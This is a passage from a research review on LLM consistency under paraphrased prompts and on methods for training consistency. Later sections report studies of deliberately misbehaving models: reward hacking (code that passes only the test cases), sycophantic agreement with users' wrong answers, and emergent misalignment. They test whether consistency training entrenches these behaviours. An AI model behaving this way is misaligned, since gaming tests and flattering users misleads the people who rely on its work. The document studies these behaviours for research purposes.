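Most rewordings leave the answer to a multiple-choice question the same, but in an open-ended task they often change at least the first few words of the response. Under POSIX, "Cardiff is the capital of Wales" and "The capital of Wales is Cardiff" are different responses. Sharpening would therefore raise the score mostly on open-ended tasks, where instruct models did worst with paraphrases. Sharpening probably isn't the only cause, because Chatterjee and colleagues found that POSIX also tends to be higher when responses differ more in meaning.

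*Causal Understanding by LLMs* (Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci, 2025) provides direct evidence that instruction tuning alone can sharpen a model's probabilities. Models sorted sentences from medical abstracts into four types of claim about cause and effect. Entropy measured the spread of each model's probabilities, from 0 if the model put everything on one option to 1.39 if it treated all four alike. The base model Pythia scored 1.32 at both 7B and 12B. Dolly, which is Pythia after instruction tuning, scored 0.91 at 7B and 0.53 at 12B, but it was no more accurate, and all four models were close to guessing. The experiment doesn't show whether preference training sharpens the probabilities further.

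How developers do instruction tuning also affects consistency. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) found that conventional instruction tuning often left models with a higher POSIX score than their base model, and did so for Llama-3 8B on every dataset. Giving less weight to the words of the response during training consistently lowered the score. This fits the idea that pushing a model hard towards particular responses makes it more sensitive to prompt wording, but it doesn't prove that this is the cause.

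The prompt can change whether the base or the tuned model is more sensitive to paraphrasing. Base models often need an example in the prompt to produce an answer in the right form. With no example, Llama-2 7B's POSIX score for paraphrased MMLU questions, where higher means more sensitive, was 0.16 for the base model and 0.135 for the chat version. With one example, the scores were 0.035 and 0.064. For Mistral, one example cut the base model's template score from 1.22 to 0.20 but the instruct model's only from 1.46 to 1.39. Some of the apparent effect of alignment training may therefore come from giving the base model too little guidance. Fierro and colleagues tried to choose a natural prompt for each model, so the base and tuned models received different ones.

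### Testing each stage of training

A better comparison would use one model saved after each stage of its training. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on an open series of models, describes three stages after pretraining: supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. The developers have released a checkpoint of the 7B model from each stage.

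*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) used these four versions to test how well the model recalls information from its prompt. The base model failed 194 times out of 400. Failures fell to 58 after supervised fine-tuning, then to 49 after DPO and 48 after reinforcement learning. Most of the drop came with supervised fine-tuning, but this pattern may not hold for paraphrases. According to the study, comparing stages also doesn't isolate the effect of a training objective, because each stage uses different data.

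*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) examines 13 versions of Olmo 3 7B, all from the same base model. Six of them went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, without supervised fine-tuning or DPO. The study measures how varied the models' outputs are, but a paraphrase test on the same versions could show whether reinforcement learning affects consistency by itself.

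Such a test would still need a way to prompt the base model. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), which compares stages of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, gives three worked examples to the base models only. It tries the examples with and without their lists and other formatting to check whether the models are copying the layout. For a paraphrase test, it would be safer to give every version of the model the same examples, because examples reduce sensitivity to wording.

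### Opinions and values

Alignment training often targets how a model handles controversial subjects, so it may affect consistency most on those subjects. Opinion questions have no reference answer, so a tester can check only whether the model's answers agree with each other.

In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) used GPT-4 to write most of their more than 8,000 questions, which cover over 300 topics in four languages. For example, one question is whether euthanasia is morally acceptable, and its paraphrase begins "In your view". They measured how much the probabilities that each model gave to supporting or opposing a topic varied between wordings. They tested chat models and the base versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Yi.

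The large models were at least as consistent as the human participants, who answered a subset of the questions. Base models were more consistent than fine-tuned ones, and their consistency varied little between topics. Fine-tuned models, like people, were less consistent on some topics, such as euthanasia, than on others, such as women's rights. Across different questions on the same topic, the base version of Llama 3 was about 60% more consistent than the fine-tuned one. Because these were different questions rather than paraphrases, lower consistency isn't always a fault. For example, someone can reasonably think that euthanasia is wrong but should be legal.

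The measure also favours models whose probabilities are close to even. It builds on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for two identical sets of probabilities and 1 for two that don't overlap at all. If a rewording moves a model from 55% in favour to 45%, the divergence is 0.007. If it moves a model from 95% to 5%, the divergence is 0.71. The most probable answer changes in both cases, but the second model looks about a hundred times less consistent. If the base models had flatter probabilities, as Pythia did, they would look more consistent on every topic. Checking this would require comparing the models' most probable answers.

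More recent chat models still change some of their answers when questions are reworded. *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt* (Alhetelah and Ahmad, 2026) tested five of them on 200 opinion questions with five paraphrases each, allowing only "Yes", "No" or "Neither" as an answer. In the most consistent model, DeepSeek Reasoner, about 91% of answers matched the model's most common answer to the question. Raw agreement like this can be high because a model gives the same answer to most questions. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was between 0.64 and 0.67 for DeepSeek Reasoner, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 0.31 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B.

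Some of the changed answers may be reasonable, because paraphrases can differ slightly in meaning. One paraphrase set includes both "Should governments eliminate tuition fees for university-level education?" and a question about whether it would be fair to make university accessible "without financial burden". Someone who prefers grants for poorer students could answer no to the first and yes to the second. These differences matter more for opinions than for facts, and one person checked all the paraphrases.

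Alhetelah and Ahmad conclude that consistency depends more on alignment and the design of a model's reasoning than on model size. Their experiment can't establish this, because they didn't test any base models or more than one size of any model.

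## Training a model to answer paraphrases alike

General alignment training changes consistency only as a by-product, whereas consistency training aims at it directly. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, use a general formula that covers many of its methods. For a question x and two versions of the prompt, τ₁ and τ₂, training minimises

E[d(f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂))],

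where f is whatever the developer wants to keep the same, such as the model's output, and d measures how much it differs between the two versions. A model that gave the same reply to every question would bring this to zero, and BERT's accuracy collapsed when Elazar and colleagues trained it on a consistency objective alone. A usable method therefore also needs something that keeps the answers sensible, and the methods differ mainly in where they get it.

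### Known correct answers

A developer who has questions with known answers can write several wordings of each question and fine-tune the model on all of them with the same answer. For wordings x₁ to xₙ and a correct answer y, training minimises

−(1/n) Σ log P(y given xᵢ).

This formula reaches zero only when the model gives y a probability of 1 in every wording. It doesn't compare the model's answers across wordings, so it makes the model consistent only by training it to answer each wording correctly. Choi's fine-tuning on RoParQ also relies on known answers.

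Zhao and colleagues added a second training stage in 2024, which *Flip-Flop Consistency* summarises. After the fine-tuning, the model writes several responses to each input, and the developer scores them for format and for correctness against the known answer. The developer then pairs better responses with worse ones and uses the pairs for preference training similar to DPO. After both stages, Vicuna-13B, an open chat model from 2023, was more consistent across paraphrases than GPT-4.

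The first stage alone has produced mixed results. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) tested it in systems that search a collection of documents and pass what they find to a language model (Llama-3.1-8B). On MuSiQue, whose questions each require several facts, fine-tuning on reworded questions raised accuracy from 8% to 22% and the share of answer pairs that a judge model rated consistent from 48% to 69%. On TriviaQA, however, accuracy fell from 56% to 24% after fine-tuning, and consistency fell from 78% to 58%.

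The paper suggests that fine-tuning penalises correct answers written in a different form from the reference answer, such as "16 November 2025" instead of "November 16th, 2025". This probably doesn't explain the poor result on TriviaQA, because a model trained on the reference forms should match them more often.

Training takes little compute, especially with LoRA. Most of the work is in collecting correct answers and paraphrases that preserve them. In the same study, Llama-3.1-70B paraphrased questions from HotpotQA, another dataset whose questions require several facts. The untrained system scored 37.0% on the original questions, 36.4% on paraphrases written with access to the correct answer, and 27.4% on paraphrases written without it. One paraphrase changed a question about a person's nationality into one about their ethnic background, so fine-tuning on that pair would teach the model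 a wrong answer.

### The model's majority answer

Without known answers, a developer can use the model's own answers to different versions of a prompt. Zhou and colleagues proposed an early method of this kind, swarm distillation, in 2022. It trains the model's output for each version towards its outputs for the others. *Flip-Flop Consistency* includes a proof that this amounts to training every version towards the average. If q₁ to q_K are the model's probabilities under K versions and p is the set of probabilities in training, then

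(1/K) Σ KL(qᵢ‖p) = KL(q̄‖p) + a constant.

Here q̄ is the average of the q's, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose a model gives the right label a probability of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2 in four versions. Swarm distillation pulls all four towards 0.65, which improves the weak version and worsens the three good ones.

Flip-Flop Consistency takes its target from a vote instead:

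1. The model classifies the same item under each of 4 to 15 prompt templates, depending on the dataset. Its answer is the label with the highest average log-probability per token.
2. If more than half of the templates produce the same label, that label becomes the target. Otherwise, training skips the item.
3. Training raises the probability of the target label under every template.
4. An extra term finds the templates under which the model preferred the target most clearly. It draws these templates closer together and pulls the rest towards their average.

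In the example above, if the extra term used the two most confident templates, it would pull the other two towards 0.85. When all the templates agree with high confidence, the term only draws them closer together.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 11 classification datasets, one at a time. On average, pairwise agreement rose by 11.6 points, while swarm distillation lowered it by 0.4. F1, a score out of 100 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, rose by 8.9 points. Without the extra term, the gains were 11.7 and 8.4 points, so the simple vote accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The effect also carried over to other tasks. When the researchers trained on one dataset and tested on another, agreement rose in 64 of 80 combinations. These experiments varied only the template, so they don't show how well the method works on reworded questions.

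When most templates produce the wrong label, training makes the model more consistently wrong. If six of ten templates produce a wrong label and four the right one, training pushes all ten towards the wrong label. If it succeeds, agreement on that item becomes perfect and accuracy falls from 40% to zero. Something like this happened on WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The model had a majority label for 99.6% of the items, but the F1 of those labels was 1.2, probably because the model almost always answered no. Training raised agreement on WiC from 85.0% to 87.0% and lowered F1 from 11.5 to 10.0.

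Voting across wordings amplifies a model's existing tendency to be right or wrong. If a model has an independent 60% chance of being right on each of five wordings, the majority is right 68% of the time, but with a 40% chance it is right 32% of the time. Answers to real rewordings aren't independent, but Faghih and colleagues found the same pattern. On the school-level math problems in GSM8K, all 13 of their models scored 2 to 5 points higher when judged by their most frequent answer to each question than when their scores were averaged over wordings. On the obscure facts in SimpleQA, which the models usually get wrong, voting lowered the score for 11 of the 13 and raised it only for GPT-4.1, the most accurate.

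A model trained on inaccurate labels can still perform well, however. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, the majority labels had an F1 of 37.8 but the trained model reached 70.3. This can happen if the mistakes in the labels follow no pattern, so that they partly cancel out during training. The model may also have already had the knowledge and mainly learned how to express it under these templates.

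The method still requires some correct answers, because the researchers kept the version of the model with the highest F1 on a labelled validation set of 56 to 1,000 items. They also chose the settings by hand for each dataset. Training used LoRA and took about 3 to 23 hours per dataset, on a single A100 (a data-centre graphics processor) for the larger datasets.

### Rewards for agreement

Votes are hard to count when the answers are long explanations, because two are rarely identical. Reinforcement learning can instead use degrees of similarity. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* introduces Con-RAG, which rewards each response for resembling the responses to other wordings of the same question.

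Suppose a model answers four wordings of "What is the capital of Australia?", and similarity is 1 for identical answers and 0 for different ones. Each answer's agreement reward is its average similarity to the other three. If the developer knows the correct answer, each answer that matches it gets one more point.

| Wording | Answer | Similarity to the other three | Agreement reward | Reward with a known answer |
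|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Canberra | 1, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| B | Canberra | 1, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| C | Canberra | 1, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| D | Sydney | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

If three of the answers were Sydney and one Canberra, each Sydney answer would earn an agreement reward of 0.67 and the Canberra answer would earn 0. The extra point for a correct answer would raise Canberra's total to 1, above Sydney's 0.67. With these weights, a wrong answer can never earn more than a right one, because agreement is worth at most one point.

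The rewards in the table are not enough for training because the algorithm compares responses to the same wording, so the model has to answer each wording several times, with some randomness. Suppose it answers each wording four times, and always says Canberra to A, B and C, but says Sydney three times and Canberra once to D. The one Canberra under D matches every response to the other wordings and earns 1, while each Sydney earns 0. The algorithm subtracts the average for that wording (0.25) and divides by the standard deviation (0.43). Canberra then scores about 1.7 and Sydney −0.6, so training makes Canberra more likely under D. Under A, B and C, every response earns 0.75, so each scores zero after the average is subtracted and those answers stay as they are. If the model had never said Canberra to D, all four responses would have earned zero and the method could not have corrected them.

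During training, each question had six paraphrases, and the model generated four responses to each. The researchers measured similarity with BLEU, which counts overlapping words and, for longer answers, also overlapping pairs of words. Comparing every response with all the responses to other paraphrases would take 480 comparisons per question, so they compared each response with three of those chosen at random, which takes 72. When they used no correct answers, they added a small penalty for moving away from the original model, to stop the trained model from giving every question the same bland reply.

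The table compares methods on two sets of questions that need longer answers. ELI5 contains requests for simple explanations, and Natural Questions contains questions that people typed into Google. A judge model checked whether each answer was correct and whether pairs of answers gave the same information.

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Uses reference answers | ELI5 correct | ELI5 consistent | Natural Questions correct | Natural Questions consistent |
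|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 74% | 62.8% | 61% | 53.2% |
| Fine-tuning on several wordings | Yes | 51% | 40.8% | 22% | 36.2% |
| Zhao and colleagues' method | Yes | 58% | 49.0% | 53% | 52.1% |
| Agreement reward | No | 78% | 72.7% | 59% | 59.3% |

For long answers, training on reference answers made the model worse on every measure in the table. A reference is only one of many good explanations, and the model may have learned its style rather than its content. The researchers adapted Zhao and colleagues' method to a system that retrieves documents, so their experiment is not a replication of the original work. Almost all the accuracy figures in the paper are whole percentages, which suggests about 100 test questions per dataset, so differences like 61% against 59%, or even 74% against 78%, mean little.

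On TriviaQA, where the answers are short and known, the combined reward raised accuracy from 56% to 77% and consistency from 77.8% to 91.3%. Part of the consistency gain comes from handling differences in the retrieved documents, because the search often returns different pages when a question is reworded. When every wording received the same documents, consistency rose from 88.5% to 93.0%. This smaller gain better indicates what the method might do for a model that answers from memory.

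An experiment with the smaller Qwen2.5-3B tested the two parts of the reward separately and together. The model's consistency on TriviaQA was 73.0% before training, 75.0% after training with the accuracy reward alone, 79.0% with the agreement reward alone and 81.8% with both. Adding the agreement reward to the accuracy reward also raised accuracy from 54% to 60%, the highest in the experiment.

A reward based on shared words could teach the model to repeat stock phrases. To test this, the researchers replaced BLEU with BERTScore, which uses another language model to compare meanings. On Natural Questions, the answers shared fewer words, but their consistency scores from the judge were about the same as before (60.1% against 59.3%). The gains therefore don't seem to depend on repeated wording. BERTScore used 37% more GPU power. Even with BLEU, the method takes a lot of compute, because it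 updates every parameter. The researchers ran it on eight A100s.

### Matching internal states

Training can also act on a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes between reading the prompt and writing the answer. Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, measured these states for 100 requests with ten paraphrases each. The hidden states for the paraphrase with the worst response tended to be further from those for the original request than paraphrases normally are from each other. This distance correlated modestly (0.36) with the loss of quality.

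Their method, latent adversarial paraphrasing, makes artificial changes to the hidden states instead of writing paraphrases. It starts from a request x with a good response y and alternates between two loops. The inner loop freezes the model and looks for the largest change δ that it can add to the hidden states without making y much less likely:

maximise ‖δ‖ subject to |J(δ) − J(0)| ≤ ε,

where J is the model's loss on y, which rises as y becomes less likely. The outer loop then freezes δ and trains the model to produce y despite the change. The limit ε stands in for keeping the meaning, but it doesn't guarantee that δ corresponds to any real paraphrase. It also leaves the outer loop little to correct, which may be why the gains are small.

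Fu and Barez report the probability that a judge model prefers a response over GPT-4's response to the original wording. The table gives the average over paraphrases and the result for the worst wording of each request.

| Training | Llama-3-8B, average | Llama-3-8B, worst | Mistral 7B, average | Mistral 7B, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.4% | 1.4% | 12.6% | 0.0% |
| With 10,000 added paraphrases | 13.8% | 1.8% | 12.4% | 1.6% |
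| Matching outputs across paraphrases | 11.6% | 3.1% | 10.5% | 1.0% |
| Latent adversarial paraphrasing | 15.5% | 2.0% | 14.1% | 1.6% |

The method has the best average for both models, but for Llama its advantage over ordinary fine-tuning is only 0.1 points, which is too small to be meaningful with 100 requests. In a separate table of each component's contribution, the same method scores 17.9% on average and 5.0% in the worst case with the same model and benchmark. Changes in the set-up, or chance, may therefore affect the scores more than the method does. The method needs no paraphrases and adds no delay when the model answers, but it needs good responses to train on, and its inner loop adds computation to training.

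Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compare training on a model's internal states with training on its outputs. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Each training example pairs a clean prompt, such as a multiple-choice question, with the same prompt plus a remark that the user likes a particular wrong answer.

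To match outputs, they used a method that Chua and colleagues had developed. The model answers the clean prompt, and fine-tuning then teaches it to give that response to the prompt with the remark. To match activations, which are the values at each layer of the model, they minimised

the average of ‖h(prompt with remark) − h₀(clean prompt)‖²,

where h is the activation in the model during training and h₀ the activation in the original model. The average runs over all layers and over the tokens at the end that both prompts share. A preliminary test suggested that this could work. When the researchers copied the clean prompt's activations into Gemma 2 2B while it read the prompt with the remark, the model avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time, up from 49%.

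They then trained five Google models and tested them on questions from the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU. The table shows how often each model avoided the wrong answer the user suggested, and its accuracy on the unmodified questions.

| Model | Avoided, before | Avoided, outputs matched | Avoided, activations matched | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, outputs matched | Accuracy, activations matched |
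|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 61.6% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 76.9% | 78.7% | 77.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |

The two methods worked about equally well on the four Gemma models, with gains of 10 to 15 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash had less room to improve, and only matching its outputs made a clear difference. Matching outputs is also easier, since it takes one pass of ordinary fine-tuning over the data and doesn't require access to the model's activations.

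The target responses should come from the model itself. When the researchers fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on responses from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, its accuracy fell to 66.4%. But the model's own response to the clean prompt can be wrong, in which case the method teaches it to repeat the error.

Gautam and colleagues tried two more internal targets: attention, which determines how much the model draws on each earlier token, and the intermediate values in the layers that process each token separately. On one held-out test of sycophancy, averaged over five open models, matching either one worked much better than matching outputs, and matching attention worked best. On another test, matching activations worked best. No single target has done best across these studies.

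### Irrelevant cues and paraphrases

Adding an irrelevant cue to a prompt, like paraphrasing it, leaves the correct answer unchanged. But only a paraphrase rewords the question. A model can learn to ignore a user's stated preference without learning that two differently worded questions mean the same thing. These results therefore apply most directly to phrases that seek agreement, such as those Takayama and colleagues added to yes/no questions.

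Methods that match internal states are also harder to apply to paraphrases, because they compare activations on the same tokens in both prompts. "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city is France's capital?" share some words in a different order, but their endings match only at the question mark. In a multiple-choice test, the answer options after the question would also match, so a developer could compare the activations there.

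Matching outputs is easier to apply to paraphrases, because a developer can use the response to one wording as the training target for another. The hard part is choosing which response to copy. If one prompt contains a misleading remark, the response to the prompt without it is the obvious target, but two ordinary paraphrases don't differ in this way. The developer can instead use the majority answer across several wordings.

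### Rewording the question before answering

A developer who can't retrain a model can ask it to reword each question before answering, in the hope of finding a wording it handles well. Faghih and colleagues tried this because models often failed on the original question but answered at least one paraphrase correctly.

With GPT-3.5 on SimpleQA, correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. The model declined to answer about 20% of the questions, down from 51%. Among the questions it attempted, the share of correct answers fell from 19% to 15%. Only about one in ten of the additional attempts was right, so much of the apparent recovery of knowledge may come from the model guessing more often. This could still be useful if something else can check the answers, but it makes the model less trustworthy for someone who has to rely on them.

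Rewriting also did badly in tests by Fu and Barez, who had the fine-tuned models rewrite each request in their preferred form. The average win rate against GPT-4 fell from 15.4% to 6.7% for Llama-3-8B and from 12.6% to 7.4% for Mistral 7B. Small models may change the meaning of a request when rewriting it, so the response addresses the wrong question.

Another option is to ask the model the same question in several wordings and take the most common answer. This avoids relying on a single rewrite, but five wordings take about five times as much computation per question. A wrong majority answer does the same harm here as in training, although the developer can stop using the vote at any time.

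### Choosing a method

The right method depends mostly on whether the developer has correct answers and how long the answers are.

| Situation | Method to try | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Short known answers, small budget | Fine-tuning on several checked wordings, with LoRA | Collecting answers and checking paraphrases |
| Short known answers, several large processors | Reinforcement learning with rewards for accuracy and agreement | Generating and comparing many responses |
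| Few known answers, a fixed set of labels, a model that is usually right | Training on the majority answer | Hours on one processor, plus a labelled validation set |
| Long answers without a single correct version | Agreement reward with a penalty for moving away from the original model | Several large processors, plus a separate check of accuracy |
| A known kind of misleading cue | Training on the model's own responses to clean prompts | One pass of ordinary fine-tuning |
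| No access to the model's parameters | Majority vote over several wordings | Several answers for every question |

A developer considering training on the majority answer should first collect correct answers for one or two hundred questions and check how often the majority is right. If it is usually right, the simple vote is the sensible starting point, since the extra term in Flip-Flop Consistency added little. The money is better spent on collecting more correct answers if the majority is usually wrong. Latent adversarial paraphrasing is harder to recommend for now because its gains over ordinary fine-tuning are small and uncertain.

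## What consistency training can damage

Training a model to answer paraphrases consistently can raise its consistency score while making the model worse. A model can get the full reward for consistency by giving the same answer to every question, by repeating the same error for every paraphrase of a question, or by ignoring details that change the correct answer.

### Agreement without correctness

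*Co-rewarding* (2025) includes an example in which a model trained to match its own majority vote gave "0" as its final answer to a math problem. The answer was wrong, but it made the model's attempts agree. In a more extreme case from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-3B was trained on science questions with a similar reward. Its performance improved at first, then collapsed after 500 training steps as it converged on a single output. Only models with extra math pretraining benefited from this reward. Both studies compared repeated attempts at one prompt, but a model rewarded for consistency across paraphrases can also earn that reward by repeating one answer, whether or not it is correct.

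*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) analyses how such a reward reinforces an error. In the simplest version, the reward for an answer is its current probability p, the chance that another attempt will agree with it. The average reward is Σp², and training favours answers whose reward is above the average. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 50% of the time, the right answer 30% and another wrong answer 20%. The average reward is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, so only the more common wrong answer has an above-average reward, and it gradually displaces the right one.

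A developer can add a term to the training objective that encourages the model to keep trying different answers. Hwang and Hwang prove that if this term treats all answers alike, it can keep the right answer from disappearing but can't make it more likely than a wrong answer the model favours. In their test on competition math, a bonus for rare answers preserved more correct answers among the model's attempts but lowered the accuracy of a single attempt.

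Training on a majority vote across paraphrases has the same weakness, and wrong majorities may be common on hard questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), which studied voting when a model answers rather than in training, found that it made small models less accurate on most of the hard science problems tested. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) suggests stopping training early to avoid a collapse, though knowing when to stop is hard without some correct answers to test on.

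### Over-invariance and how to test for it

Over-invariance means giving the same answer when a change in the input changes the correct answer. Paraphrase training could cause it by training the model only on changes that don't affect the correct answer. Faulty paraphrases, like the one that changed the question about *Priscilla*, would teach over-invariance directly.

To test for it, pair each paraphrase with a minimal edit, the smallest change that gives the question a different correct answer.

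| Version | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A shop has 12 apples and sells all but 5. How many are left? | 5 |
| Paraphrase | A shop sells all except 5 of its 12 apples. How many remain? | 5 |
| Minimal edit | A shop has 12 apples and sells 5. How many are left? | 7 |

The edit only removes the words "all but", while the paraphrase rearranges the whole question, so a model that relies on how similar the questions look will tend to get the edited one wrong.

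Suppose a model correctly answers 100 original questions, each of which also has one paraphrase and one edited version. The table shows invented results before and after consistency training.

| | Edited question right | Edited question wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase right | Follows the meaning: 70 before, 70 after | Possibly over-invariant: 10 before, 25 after |
| Paraphrase wrong | Sensitive to wording: 15 before, 3 after | Fails on both: 5 before, 2 after |

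Accuracy on the paraphrases rises from 80% to 95%, but accuracy on the edited questions falls from 85% to 73%, and the model still gets both versions right for only 70 questions. A report needs both scores because the paraphrase score alone doesn't show the damage.

A wrong answer to an edited question is a sign of over-invariance only if it repeats the old answer. If the model answers 5 to the edited question about apples, it has probably missed the edit, but if it answers 17, it has made some other mistake. With yes/no questions there is only one wrong answer, so the tester can't tell these cases apart. Takayama and colleagues used antonym questions with this limitation, such as "Is this safe?" and "Is this dangerous?"

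The size of the edit matters too, because a model may react to any change in the text, regardless of its meaning. *Compared to What?* (2026) controls for this with paraphrases that change about the same share of tokens as the edits. GPT-5.2 wrote them for 100 medical case descriptions with four targeted edits each. It had up to 50 attempts to get within half a percentage point of the edit's share, and the paraphrases that still missed all changed too few tokens. If a model's answers change as often after these paraphrases as after the edits, its reaction to the edits is weak evidence that it understood them.

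*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses both kinds of change on math problems. One set of variants edits the numbers, which changes the answer, and another paraphrases the text, with an automatic check that every number stays the same. Number edits are easy to produce and grade, but they don't test whether a model responds correctly to wording that changes the answer, such as "all but".

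### Seven methods tested on misbehaving models

Consistency training can also reinforce bad behaviour that a model already has. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this at the UK AI Security Institute with 108 models that they had deliberately trained to misbehave. They started with seven open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and trained separate versions for four kinds of misbehaviour:

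- **Reward hacking:** the model cheats to get a high score, for example by writing code that only works on the test cases.
- **Emergent misalignment:** after training on risky financial advice, the model also gives harmful answers on other subjects.
- **Sycophancy:** the model learns to confirm users' answers from about 20 math examples in which the user is right, then also confirms wrong answers.
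- **Spurious correlation:** the model rates restaurant reviews as positive because they mention the ambiance.

Each of the five smaller models went through this training five times for each of the four misbehaviours, and each of the two 70B models went through it once per misbehaviour, for a total of 108 training runs (5 × 4 × 5 + 2 × 4).

They then applied seven consistency methods. Five of these generate answers to new prompts and fine-tune the model on the results. In three of the five, the model keeps its most confident answer, revises a draft, or scores its own answer. In the other two, another model chooses among answers generated in different ways, or checks that the answer stays the same in another format. The remaining two methods, like those that Irpan and colleagues compared, match the model's outputs or activations between a clean prompt and one with a misleading cue.

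None of the seven methods rewords the question. The closest one varies the prompt template to compare plain answers, step-by-step reasoning and JSON. The study is therefore only indirect evidence about paraphrase training.

The table shows how often each misbehaviour occurred before consistency training, the share of runs in which its rate fell, and the average change in percentage points. The averages cover only the models with up to 20B parameters.

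| Misbehaviour | Rate before | Runs in which it fell | Change, five answer-based methods | Change, outputs matched | Change, activations matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76.1% | 63% | −9.1 | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | 18.0% | 72% | −1.8 | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Spurious correlation | 40.3% | 50% | −0.3 | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | 77.6% | 25% | +4.2 | +10.0 | +18.8 |

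Reward hacking and emergent misalignment generally fell, while sycophancy usually rose. The results varied widely between runs, often by more than the average change.

The large improvements from matching outputs and activations may be misleading. After this training, the models averaged 25.7% and 28.2% on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Models trained with the other five methods averaged about 52%. A model that can barely answer questions may be unable to cheat on a test, and it may agree with a user's wrong arithmetic because it can't check the arithmetic. Irpan and colleagues used similar methods with little loss of accuracy, so the damage probably comes from how Africa and Mani applied them.

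A control experiment suggests that much of the improvement had little to do with consistency. The researchers fine-tuned each model on a single answer it had generated for each prompt, without comparing or selecting answers. Reward hacking still fell in 70% of runs and emergent misalignment in 80%. Sycophancy hardly changed on average (−0.7 points), which suggests that choosing or revising answers increases it. But only the method that compares formats raised sycophancy significantly more than the control did, and most of the methods also sampled answers with more randomness than the control.

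Africa and Mani think that reward hacking falls because it is brittle, with the model cheating in a different way each time, while sycophancy is a stable habit that survives changes in the prompt. As evidence, they compared the answers of an 8B and a 70B model to the same prompts, and the answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. However, a difference between two models doesn't show how stable either one is when its prompt changes. The pattern also didn't hold at 70B, where reward hacking rose in all ten runs, by 23 points on average. They suggest that larger models cheat more coherently, which would fit their theory, but they didn't test this.

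### Base and instruct models

Africa and Mani also compared the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B, averaging over the five answer-based methods. The table shows the percentage-point change in each misbehaviour.

| Misbehaviour | Base model | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | +19.8 | −0.2 |
| Reward hacking | −16.0 | −14.9 |
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +1.8 |
| Emergent misalignment | −2.6 | −0.3 |

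They conclude that RLHF protects a model from becoming more sycophantic. Their explanation is that RLHF changes how a method's scores relate to misbehaviour. A method that keeps the highest-scoring answer will increase sycophancy when sycophantic answers tend to score higher. But their measurements mostly showed little relationship between score and misbehaviour, so this explanation is weak.

The comparison can't show that RLHF is responsible either, because Meta aligned its Llama instruct models with supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling (keeping only the best of several responses) and DPO, according to Rahman and colleagues. It is safer to conclude that general alignment training as a whole seems to have protected this one model. This can still help a developer decide the order of training. Africa and Mani recommend dealing with sycophancy before consistency training and testing for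 misbehaviour again afterwards.

The models' starting behaviour may also explain why Irpan and colleagues found that the same kind of training reduced sycophancy. They used ordinary models, whose answers to clean prompts were usually sound, so copying those answers helped. Africa and Mani say their models often misbehaved even on clean prompts. This claim is less convincing for sycophancy, because their example of a clean prompt only asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and gives the model no opinion to agree with.

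### The case for optimising consistency

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should train models for consistency much more widely. Standard training evaluates each response separately, so it can miss problems that appear only when we compare responses. For example, a reply that agrees with a user may look reasonable until we see the model agree with another user who holds the opposite view. They also argue that specifying how two answers should be related is often easier than specifying the right behaviour for every prompt, and that existing models can do much of the checking.

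Their proposal covers answers that should change as well as answers that should stay the same. The developer specifies a relation between prompts and the relation that should then hold between the answers. A function φ is 0 if the answers meet this requirement and −1 if they don't. Training maximises

L + λE[φ],

where L rewards the model for matching known answers or staying close to a reference model, and λ sets the weight given to consistency. They include L because a model can satisfy a consistency requirement in trivial ways.

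In the apple example, the paraphrase should have the same answer as the original question, and the edited question should have a different one. A model that always answers 5 meets only the first requirement, so including edited questions would discourage over-invariance. It wouldn't remove every error, since a model that answers 6 to the original, 6 to the paraphrase and 8 to the edited question meets both requirements but is wrong each time.

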